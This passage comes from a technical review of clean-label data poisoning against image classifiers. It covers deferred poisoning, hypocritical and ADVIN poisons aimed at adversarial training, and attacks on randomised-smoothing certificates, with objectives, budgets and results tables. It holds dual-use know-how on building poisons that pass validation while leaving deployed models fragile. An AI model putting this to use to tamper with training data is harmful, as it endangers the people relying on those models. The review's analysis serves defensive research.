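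Raising the perturbation budget above the recommended 3/255 did not help deferred poisoning much. On VGG16, both larger budgets lowered clean accuracy further, and accuracy under attack rose slightly. On both ResNets, accuracy under attack fell a little further, but so did clean accuracy. Of the three settings, 3/255 is the best for an attacker who wants the poisoned model to pass validation.

He and colleagues also tested robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training. On SVHN it left a VGG16 network at 93% accuracy at all three budgets. A ResNet18 fell to 17% at 5/255 but only to 42% at 8/255. A stronger poison should not do less damage, so chance probably affects some of these figures strongly. He and colleagues give one number per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

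#### A PGD attack weaker than FGSM

In this experiment, every network kept more accuracy under PGD than under FGSM. The clean VGG16 scored 71% under PGD and 65% under FGSM, and its poisoned counterpart, trained at 3/255, scored 21% and 14%. PGD should be the stronger attack. It takes many steps towards higher loss within the same limit as FGSM's single step, so a well-configured version finds at least about as many errors. PGD was far stronger than FGSM against an ordinary network in the CURE experiments. It was also stronger in the nine-network comparison, where it found smaller successful changes than FGSM every time.

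The most likely cause is a PGD attack with too few steps, or steps too small to use the whole budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness, and their warning applies here. The poisoned network's true accuracy at this budget is still at most 14%, because any error that FGSM finds is a real error. A stronger attack would probably lower the clean network's 65%, which could shrink the 51-point difference between the two networks.

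### How much of the data the attacker must alter

The main experiments poison every training picture. In the longer version of their paper from 2024, He and colleagues also trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with only part of the data altered:

| Share of pictures altered | Accuracy | FGSM robustness | PGD robustness | DeepFool robustness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 89% | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 88% | 2.53 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
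| 40% | 87% | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 86% | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

At 20%, the attack caused no clear harm. DeepFool robustness was 13% lower than for the clean network, but robustness to PGD was slightly higher and robustness to FGSM was 36% higher. Nothing in the attack should make a network more robust to FGSM, so the increase suggests how much these measurements can vary by chance.

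At 40%, accuracy was 2 points lower than the clean network's, PGD robustness was 24% lower, FGSM robustness 27% lower and DeepFool robustness 39% lower. The fall in FGSM robustness is smaller than its unexplained rise at 20%, so it would not be convincing alone. The steady decline in DeepFool robustness over all six rows is better evidence that the poison has an effect at partial doses.

Robustness falls sooner than accuracy as more of the training pictures are poisoned. Poisoning the first 60% lowered accuracy by 3 points and DeepFool robustness by 45%. Poisoning the remaining 40% lowered accuracy by another 11 points and DeepFool robustness by a further 28% of its original value. Most of the accuracy loss that might reveal the attack therefore comes from poisoning the last clean pictures. Clean pictures also protect accuracy against availability poisons, but here that helps the attacker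 because it makes the attack harder to notice.

### Errors under random noise

A model can encounter random noise even if nobody attacks it, so He and colleagues added four kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 validation pictures. Gaussian noise is the most common kind. Poisson noise simulates low light, speckle noise varies with the local brightness, and Rayleigh noise simulates light scattering in the atmosphere. The table gives accuracy for the clean-trained network first and the poisoned one second.

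| Noise added to validation pictures | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89% / 75% | 81% / 76% | 78% / 73% |
| Gaussian | 80% / 45% | 60% / 41% | 63% / 37% |
| Poisson | 71% / 47% | 63% / 49% | 61% / 50% |
| Speckle | 72% / 48% | 62% / 41% | 65% / 38% |
| Rayleigh | 82% / 44% | 66% / 43% | 68% / 42% |

The poisoned networks lost more accuracy than the clean ones in all twelve comparisons. With Gaussian noise, the clean VGG16 lost 9 points and the poisoned one lost 30. The smallest difference was for ResNet50 with Poisson noise, where the clean network lost 17 points and the poisoned one lost 23. These results are the most consistent evidence in the paper, and they don't depend on how well anyone configured an adversarial attack.

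The result depends on the strength of the noise, which He and colleagues do not state. Gaussian noise raised the clean VGG16's error rate from 11% to 20%, though they describe it as "virtually unaffected", and the clean ResNet18 lost 21 points of accuracy, so the noise was strong enough to impair ordinary networks. With much weaker noise, the clean and poisoned networks might both perform well. The road-sign example in the paper's introduction also involves fog and rain, which change whole regions of a picture, but the experiments include no pictures with either.

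### Where the attack is hardest to notice

Validation is least likely to expose the poison on TinyImageNet. ResNet18 lost no accuracy to two decimal places, and the other two networks lost one point each, which is too little to attract attention. The next smallest loss was 2 points, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the pictures altered, but that network kept 61% of its DeepFool robustness, compared with 30% to 33% on TinyImageNet. An attacker who can alter every picture therefore does clearly better on TinyImageNet.

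However, the evidence of harm on TinyImageNet is weaker than the DeepFool figures suggest. The loss of robustness was small under PGD, possibly because the search was coarse. The loss may also make little practical difference against a capable adversary. DeepFool fooled the clean ResNet18 with an average change of 0.28% of the picture's size, which is too small to see. An adversary who can make such changes can already defeat the clean network, so lowering the required change to 0.09% saves effort but makes few new attacks possible.

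The extra fragility would matter more if ordinary noise were enough to cause errors, but He and colleagues tested noise only on CIFAR-10 networks trained with every picture altered. Those networks had already lost 5 to 14 points of clean accuracy. No published experiment shows a network that both keeps its clean accuracy and fails under noise that a clean-trained network would tolerate. A noise test on the TinyImageNet networks, or on the VGG16 network with 40% of its data altered, would settle whether the attack can produce such a network.

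### Networks with backdoors also become more fragile

The deferred poisoning paper compares its poison with backdoors to show that it does something different. It reports the trigger's success rate and the network's general robustness for VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with each of five existing attacks. BadNet uses a fixed pattern as its trigger, the input-aware attack makes a new trigger for each picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The label-consistent attack leaves the labels correct. SAPA, by He, Xu and colleagues, is a sharpness-aware attack.

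| Attack | Accuracy | Trigger success | FGSM robustness | PGD robustness | DeepFool robustness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89% | – | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| SAPA | 87% | 77% | 1.34 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Input-aware | 84% | 87% | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| BadNet | 83% | 95% | 1.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Label-consistent | 85% | 90% | 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| WaNet | 84% | 58% | 2.29 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
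| Deferred poisoning | 75% | – | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

All five backdoored networks had lower DeepFool robustness than the clean one, by 15% to 46%, and lower PGD robustness, by 10% to 19%. Only WaNet's FGSM figure was above the clean network's. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that backdoors do not make a network more vulnerable. Full deferred poisoning reduces robustness far more than the backdoors do, but it also lowers accuracy far more.

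Deferred poisoning looks less effective when compared with an attack that leaves similar accuracy. With 60% of the pictures altered, it left VGG16 with 86% accuracy and DeepFool robustness of 0.65%. WaNet, which is not designed to make models fragile, left it with 84% and 0.64%. Deferred poisoning was still more harmful on the other two measures, with PGD robustness of 0.65% against 0.78% for WaNet and a much larger difference under FGSM.

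Some of the fragility at partial doses could therefore be a side effect of training on any tampered pictures, rather than of the curvature term. He and colleagues could have tested this by training a network on pictures with random changes of up to 3/255, which contain no information about the surrogate's loss. If that network had lost no robustness, the evidence that the curvature term causes the fragility would be stronger.

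### Changing the training pictures before use

Many training pipelines alter pictures before the network sees them, which can destroy a faint poison. He et al. tried several such changes, including Cutout, which hides a square patch of the picture, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The table covers ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and includes a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training data and treatment | Accuracy | FGSM robustness | PGD robustness | DeepFool robustness |
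|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 81% | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Poisoned | 76% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Poisoned, pretrained weights | 75% | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Poisoned, Cutout | 77% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Poisoned, Gaussian augmentation | 78% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Poisoned, greyscale | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Poisoned, JPEG compression | 79% | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

JPEG compression helped most, but it restored DeepFool robustness to only about half the clean level. Converting the pictures to greyscale made robustness slightly worse, which suggests that the poison is not mainly in the colours.

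Compression restored accuracy better than it restored robustness. In the longer version of the paper, a ResNet50 trained on compressed poisoned pictures reached 78% accuracy, the same as one trained on clean pictures, but its DeepFool robustness was 0.49% instead of 1.21%. An engineer who compresses pictures to save space could therefore remove the loss of accuracy that might have revealed the poison, while leaving most of the damage to robustness. He and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a network trained on compressed clean pictures, which weakens the comparison.

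### Defences during training

The researchers then trained ResNet18 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images with methods meant to produce more stable networks. The "smoothing" defence is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

| Training method on poisoned pictures | Accuracy | FGSM robustness | PGD robustness | DeepFool robustness |
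|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 76% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79% | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Smoothing | 75% | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| TRADES | 78% | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Lower input curvature | 71% | 1.93 | 1.31 | 1.54 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that can change slightly without much harm, barely affected robustness. Like JPEG compression, it did raise accuracy. With ResNet50, accuracy returned to the clean network's 78%, but DeepFool robustness was 0.39%, slightly below the undefended poisoned network's 0.45%. A team that used this method to improve accuracy would therefore get a network that seems better but is just as fragile.

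Adversarial training, smoothing and TRADES recovered about half to two thirds of the lost robustness to PGD and DeepFool, or somewhat less on some measures. He and colleagues judge these methods by whether they restore the robustness of an ordinary network trained on clean pictures, and find them "not entirely effective". That is the wrong comparison, because adversarial training on clean pictures should produce a far more robust network than ordinary training does. The paper contains no network adversarially trained on clean pictures.

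For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD with a test budget of 8/255, which is 3.1% of the full range. If 45.8% of the pictures each need a change larger than that, the average change needed over all pictures is at least 1.4%. For He and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet18, the average under PGD was 0.78%. Either the poison severely weakens adversarial training, which would be a more important finding than anything the paper claims about it, or He and colleagues' adversarial training was already mild.

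He and colleagues do not state the budget they used for adversarial training, but their accuracy figures suggest the training was mild. Strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, by about 15 points for the ResNet-18 in the comparison with CURE. Here it raised the poisoned network's accuracy by 3 points, to 2 points below that of the ordinary clean network. One run of the same adversarial training on clean pictures would show how much of the shortfall comes from the poison.

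The curvature-lowering method is the only defence that raised all three measures above the ordinary clean network's, but its accuracy was 10 points lower than that network's. With VGG16, the defence raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, though robustness to FGSM stayed slightly below the clean network's. With ResNet50, accuracy fell to 68%. The conference paper describes the method in a single sentence and gives no formula, so other researchers cannot reproduce it from the text.

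He and colleagues take the result as a reason to consider input curvature in defences. The result is not evidence that high curvature caused the fragility, because a penalty on input curvature could offset damage from any cause. The CURE experiments had already found that such a penalty makes networks trained on clean data much more robust. Gradient masking could also account for part of the gain, because all the robustness measurements in this comparison rely on gradients. He and colleagues report no gradient-free attack of the kind the CURE experiments included.

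### The cost of the attack and the lack of replication

The attack takes only hours on CIFAR-10 because it uses the Hessian-vector product, the fast substitute for the full curvature term. The longer version of the paper compares the two on six pairs of datasets and networks. The full term left DeepFool robustness 3% to 21% lower than the substitute did, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 more points, which makes the poisoning easier to notice. For VGG16 on SVHN, the full term gave 83% accuracy and 1.04% DeepFool robustness, compared with 89% and 1.10% for the substitute.

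This comparison is hard to reconcile with the reported timings, because the full term takes about a thousand times as long to compute as the substitute. If the curvature term accounts for most of the fast version's four hours, running the full version on CIFAR-10 alone would take more than five months on one card. He and colleagues may have used many cards or far fewer updates. If they used fewer updates, the two versions would differ in their number of updates as well as their curvature term.

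No independent replication or follow-up appears to have been published by October 2026, so all the evidence that deferred poisoning works comes from one group's experiments. The attack has been public since 2024, but He and colleagues published the conference version only in March 2026.

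## Poisons aimed at adversarial training

The victims in He and colleagues' main experiments train in the ordinary way. Between 2021 and 2023, other researchers had already studied victims who train for robustness, and found poisons that leave such a model as accurate as before, or more accurate, but much easier to fool.

Interest in these victims grew because adversarial training protects accuracy against many availability poisons. Error-minimising noise left an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with 22.72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but an adversarially trained one reached 83.67%. With Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising poison, the figures were 8.60% and 77.35%. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, reported these results and noted that earlier work had hardly checked whether the rescued models were still robust. They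 defined a stability attack as one that looks for changes $p_i$ to the training pictures that maximise the victim's loss under attack:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_p(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here $f_p$ is the model trained on the pictures $x_i+p_i$, and $\delta$ is an adversary's later change to a test picture. In this formula, $p_i$ and $\delta$ have the same budget ε.

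### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is any quantity $z(x)$ that a network can compute from a picture and use to predict its label. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,z(x)]>0$. It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has done their worst within the test budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,z(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

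A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps the network on clean pictures, but an adversary can reverse it. Whether a feature is robust depends on ε.

Adversarial training normally teaches a network to ignore non-robust features. Tao and colleagues prevent this by making those features stronger in the training pictures. Their attacker lowers the loss of a surrogate network $f_s$ on each picture and its correct label:

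$$\min_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_s(x_i+p_i),\,y_i)$$

They call the result a hypocritical perturbation, the name they also used when they altered verification images to hide a bad model's mistakes. The formula is the same as for error-minimising noise, but here the surrogate has had mild adversarial training, so it relies on features that withstand very small changes but not changes as large as ε.

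### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tao and colleagues prove that the attack works in a simple model. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones, all with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\sigma^2),\qquad 0<\eta\ll1$$

For example, with η = 0.1, $d$ = 300, σ = 1/3 and ε = 0.2, a weak feature averages 0.1 in the direction of the label. An adversary can shift that average to −0.1, so the feature is non-robust. The strong feature's average falls only from 1 to 0.8.

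The most accurate classifier on clean data uses all the features. It gives the strong one a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of η, and answers with the sign of the weighted sum. Tao and colleagues call this the natural classifier. Their robust classifier uses only $x_1$. In the numerical example, the two have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean inputs | Inputs under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
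| Natural | above 99.99% | 0.05% |
| Robust | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Adversarial training on clean data with budget 0.2 produces the robust classifier. If the learner gives a weak feature a positive weight, the training adversary shifts the feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the feature does more harm than good, so the learner does best by setting that weight to zero.

The hypocritical poison adds 0.2 to every feature in the direction of the correct label, which raises the weak features' average to 0.3. The training adversary can subtract only 0.2, so it uses its whole budget undoing the poison. The weak features' average returns to 0.1 and the strong feature returns to 1, as in clean data. The learner is therefore trained, in effect, on clean inputs that nobody attacks, and it learns the natural classifier, which has almost no accuracy under attack.

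A poison that shifts every feature the other way does not have this effect. It lowers a weak feature's average to −0.1. If the learner gave the feature a negative weight, the training adversary would shift the average to +0.1, where that weight is harmful. The best weight is again zero, and the learner ends up with the robust classifier. Tao and colleagues prove this for ε between η/2 and 1/2, which would explain why error-maximising poisons do comparatively little damage to adversarially trained models.

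In this example, anyone who validates on pictures from the poisoned collection would also overestimate the natural classifier's robustness. On those pictures, an adversary with budget 0.2 again only cancels the poison, so the classifier would score above 99.99% under attack, even though its accuracy under attack on clean inputs is 0.05%.

### Why a budget of 2ε is enough

In the Gaussian model, the defender needs a training budget of ε + η, or 0.3 in the example. With that budget, the training adversary can reduce the weak features' average from 0.3 to zero, so they carry no information and the learner ignores them. Tao and colleagues prove that with any smaller budget, the learner still relies on all of them.

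For other data, they prove that 2ε is sufficient. Suppose the poisoner has moved a picture by ε and a later adversary moves the clean original by ε in the opposite direction. The attacked picture is then at most 2ε from the poisoned one. A search within 2ε of the poisoned picture therefore covers everything the adversary could do to the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le2\epsilon}L(f(x_i+p_i+\delta),y_i)\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

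If the loss on the left is low for every training picture, the loss on the right is also low, whatever the model or poisoning method. When the poisoner and the later adversary have different budgets, the same argument requires the sum of their budgets.

Tao and colleagues conclude that a budget of 2ε ensures robustness, but their proof covers only the training pictures, and adversarially trained networks are often much less robust on new ones. The proof also does not show that training can reach a low loss with the larger budget. If the budget is large enough, the regions around pictures of different classes can overlap, and then no model can classify every point in those regions correctly.

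### What happened to real networks

In the main experiments, the poison, the training adversary and the test adversary each had a budget of 8/255. The table gives averages over three runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is the most reliable test that Tao and colleagues used.

| Training pictures and training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
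|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean, 8/255 | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Error-minimising noise, 8/255 | 83.67% | 50.74% | 47.25% |
| Error-maximising poison, 8/255 | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical poison, 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical poison, 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |

The hypocritical poison raised clean accuracy by 6 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 12. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy would prefer the poisoned model. On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the poison raised clean accuracy by 2 to 7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 to 15. It also lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points on five architectures other than the surrogate's.

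Another experiment supports the feature-based explanation. Tao and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 pictures slightly so that a trained network assigned them to randomly chosen classes, then labelled them with those classes. The labels looked wrong to a person, so a second network trained on these pictures could learn only from the non-robust features that the first network had used. The second network reached 27.46% accuracy on ordinary test pictures when the first had been trained on clean data, and 56.77% when the first had been trained on poisoned data. The poisoned network had therefore learned non-robust features that predict the label much better than those the clean network learned.

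Raising the training budget to 14/255, or 1.75 times the poison's, restored robustness to slightly above the clean network's, but lowered clean accuracy by 8 points compared with the poisoned network at 8/255. Tao and colleagues found 14/255 by trying different budgets and warn that this search is slow. Defences that need less computation helped less. For example, blurring the pictures raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 35.44% to 40.07%.

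Using a larger budget lowers accuracy more when the data is clean, and a defender usually doesn't know whether it is. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Clean accuracy was 81.45% at 8/255, 72.26% at 12/255 and 62.01% at 16/255. A team that always trained at 16/255, twice the usual budget, would thus lose about 19 points of accuracy to guard against a poison that might not be there. The poisoned network at 14/255 probably avoided most of this loss because the poison had made its training pictures easier to classify.

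### ADVIN and the gap in robust accuracy

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes an earlier attack, ADVIN, that did far more damage but was much easier to see. Its poison changes pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the budget of the training and test adversaries.

Like Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, ADVIN adds features of one other class to the pictures of each class and leaves the labels correct. Unlike that poison's features, ADVIN's are robust, so adversarial training does not remove them. Wang and colleagues found that poisons were almost useless against adversarial training if they either came from an ordinarily trained surrogate or pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen class. ADVIN's surrogate starts from random weights and trains adversarially on the changing poison, so it resembles the victim more closely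 than a network trained on clean pictures would.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without and with ADVIN | Accuracy under PGD, without and with ADVIN |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.14% → 56.52% | 51.71% → 0.57% |
| SVHN | 91.43% → 63.88% | 56.88% → 0.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.52% → 46.72% | 27.18% → 11.52% |

ADVIN reduced accuracy under attack by 57.6% of its original value on CIFAR-100 and by almost 99% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the training images (the share classified correctly under attack) rose above 95%, compared with about 70% for a network trained on clean images. The gap between training and test robust accuracy grew from about 18 points to more than 94. Any defender who measures robust accuracy on clean validation images would notice this gap, and the 29-point loss in clean accuracy would be suspicious even without that measurement.

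The figure of 0.57% may overstate the harm to a careful victim, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues tested other poisons and found that robustness could collapse late in training, which made the attacks look more effective than they were. They also found that a victim could avoid the collapse by using validation data to decide when to stop training.

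A larger training budget weakens ADVIN too. Trained at 16/255, the poisoned CIFAR-10 network kept 44.25% accuracy under PGD at a test budget of 8/255, compared with 52.54% for a clean one. By the argument behind the 2ε result, the training budget should be 40/255, the sum of the poison's and the test adversary's budgets. Training at that budget would ruin clean accuracy, which was only 34.50% for a network trained on clean pictures at 32/255.

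#### Partial poisoning

When Wang and colleagues used ADVIN to poison only 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the network's low robustness came from a shortage of clean pictures, and the poisoned ones helped slightly. A network trained on the clean 20% alone had 73.98% clean accuracy and 35.15% accuracy under PGD. Adding the poisoned pictures raised these to 80.57% and 37.92%. ADVIN looked much more like a stealthy attack on robustness in this test because clean accuracy was less than 5 points below normal, while accuracy under PGD was almost 14 points below normal.

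Hypocritical poison shows the same pattern. With 80% of the pictures poisoned, Tao et al. measured 43.66% accuracy under PGD, compared with 37.99% after training on the clean pictures alone. With 20% poisoned, accuracy under PGD was nearly normal, at 50.56%. He et al. tested partial doses of deferred poison but did not train on the clean pictures alone, so some of the robustness their networks lost could likewise be due to having fewer clean pictures.

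### How the training budget changes a poison's effect

The same poison can destroy accuracy, lower only robustness or do almost nothing, depending on how the victim trains. Zhang and colleagues' tests of robust error-minimising noise provide the clearest evidence. They made the noise with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for a victim who trains with 4/255, then varied the victim's budget. Each row of the table uses the same budget for training and testing, and lists the figure for the CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data before the figure for the poisoned network.

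| Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4/255 | 88.78% → 51.42% | 67.22% → 31.93% |
| 8/255 | 81.45% → 83.68% | 50.47% → 37.92% |
| 12/255 | 72.26% → 74.08% | 40.03% → 36.97% |
| 16/255 | 62.01% → 63.58% | 32.68% → 31.82% |

At a training budget of 4/255, the noise is an availability poison that clean validation pictures would expose. At 8/255 it acts as a stability attack, raising clean accuracy slightly and lowering accuracy under attack by 12.6 points. At 16/255 robustness is nearly normal, although the argument behind the 2ε result does not guarantee this, because the test budget is also 16/255 and the argument would require a training budget of 24/255. Zhang and colleagues treat the rise in clean accuracy as a failure of the noise because they wanted to discourage people from training on pictures without permission, but the rise would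 help an attacker who wants a fragile model to pass validation.

Their own alternative was a visible sticker covering 3% of each picture. At a training budget of 8/255, it lowered clean accuracy from 81.45% to 63.69% and accuracy under attack from 50.47% to 38.39%. This poison is easy to find because the sticker is visible in the pictures and the drop in clean accuracy shows up in validation.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a targeted attack that neither clean nor robust average accuracy would reveal. The attacker picks one test picture and a wrong label for it, then alters 4% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 16/255. Training on the altered pictures moves the victim's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the chosen picture with its wrong label would. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials against ResNet-18, and the validation curves with and without poison were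 "almost indistinguishable". However, the victim's adversarial training was very mild, with a budget of 2/255. Against a VGG-11 network, the attack never changed the answer for the unaltered target picture. Success also depended on training time, as one poisoned dataset never worked after 40 passes through the data but always did after 80.

### Was deferred poisoning a new threat?

He and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed their attack before. In their review of earlier work, they describe error-minimising noise, its robust variant and SAPA, and argue that such poisons are easy to detect in validation because they damage models directly. They do not mention stability attacks or ADVIN in that review.

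That argument is wrong about victims who train adversarially. In 2022, Tao and colleagues tested robust error-minimising noise, one of the poisons that He and colleagues later used for comparison. It raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 85.63% and cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 33.09%. Tao and colleagues also warned that higher clean accuracy might make practitioners more willing to deploy a poisoned model. The general idea of a clean-label poison that passes validation and harms robustness after deployment therefore predates deferred poisoning by at least two years.

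Deferred poisoning differs in its victim, which is an ordinarily trained model. The definition of a stability attack includes such models, but Tao and colleagues set them aside because they are already defenceless. In their experiments, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had 0.00% accuracy under PGD with a test budget of 8/255, with or without poison. This is a serious objection to the importance of deferred poisoning, since an adversary who can make changes of that size gains nothing from it. One possible answer is that smaller changes and random noise also matter, and experiments by He and colleagues show that both do more harm to poisoned models.

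It is unclear whether hypocritical poison has the same effect on ordinary training. It lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from 94.23% to 75.92%, a drop a defender would probably notice. The scores under attack were zero, so they don't show whether the network became more fragile.

The other new element is the explicit reward for input curvature, $Q$. The hypocritical attack minimises $L$ in its picture stage, while deferred poisoning minimises $L-Q$. None of the attacks on adversarial training described here contains a curvature term. He and colleagues can therefore claim a new method and a neglected kind of victim, but earlier attacks already did the same kind of harm.

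### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers also test poisons against robust training, but often measure success by accuracy. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poisoned data gave 74.5% test accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original images. The baseline appears to be ordinary training on clean data. If so, part of the drop comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers clean accuracy even without poison.

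Granziol gives a theoretical argument for adversarial training. In his kernel model, adversarial training smooths the learned function, making it less sensitive to input changes in the directions that a poison uses most. He proves that this weakens the poison but also makes the model worse at its task. The result concerns dirty-label backdoors, so it doesn't contradict the finding that hypocritical perturbations survive adversarial training.

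A large gap in robust accuracy can also arise without an attacker. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves this for a simplified network that trains adversarially on data in which a small share of the examples is unlearnable. The network memorises noise in those examples, and its robust error falls almost to zero on the training data but stays at about one half or more on test data, which is no better than guessing between two classes. A defender who finds a gap like ADVIN's therefore has good reason to reject the model, but must still find out whether someone tampered with the data.

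## Poisons aimed at certified robustness

Testing a network with PGD or AutoAttack shows only that those attacks fail. A certified radius comes with a proof that no smaller change to the input alters the network's answer. Poisoned training data can make this radius much smaller, though it can't make the proof false. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues demonstrated this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), four years before the deferred poisoning paper, by making faint changes to training examples while keeping their labels correct.

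### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns $f$'s most frequent answer over many copies of a picture with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

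$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.5/255 gives a perturbation of that length. The radius grows to 0.58 if $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, and shrinks to 0.06 if $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.4$.

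The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around the original picture and the moved one. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves its cloud by $r$, so if $r$ is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For that classifier, the winning class's share falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. With two classes, this stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

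Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a cautious lower limit. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, this procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

A network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones badly, so its certified radii are close to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, a method called Gaussian augmentation. Two later methods produce larger radii in some settings. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger radii.

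### An attack on the average radius

These training methods resist ordinary poisons. Mehra and colleagues made an availability poison for CIFAR-10's ship class that cut accuracy on ships from 92.71% to 0.36% under ordinary training. With Gaussian augmentation, the poison lowered the base classifier's accuracy on ships only from 88.84% to 88.38%.

They then designed a poison for victims who train for certified robustness. The attacker alters the training pictures of one target class and leaves the others alone:

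$$\min_{u}\;\tilde R(\theta^*(u))\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(u)\in\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{robust}}(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}};\theta),\quad\|u_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The set $D_{\text{poison}}$ contains the altered images $u_i$ with their correct labels, and $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the loss of the victim's robust training method. The term $\tilde R$ approximates the average certified radius of clean validation images from the target class, with a radius of zero for each image the model misclassifies.

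To lower $\tilde R$ step by step, the attacker needs its gradient, which votes do not provide. A noisy copy counts fully for one class or not at all, so a tiny change in the weights usually changes no votes. Mehra and colleagues replace each vote with the network's predicted probabilities $z_c$, which change smoothly:

$$\tilde r(x)=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_\eta[z_y(x+\eta)]\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{c\ne y}\mathbb{E}_\eta[z_c(x+\eta)]\big)\Big)$$

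where η is the Gaussian noise. A copy that the network considers 70% likely to be a ship now adds 0.7 to the ship's total. The attacker uses this formula only to make the poison. The experiments measure the damage with Cohen and colleagues' procedure and real votes.

The attacker also has to know how the trained weights respond to a change in the pictures. If training ends at a minimum of the loss, calculus gives

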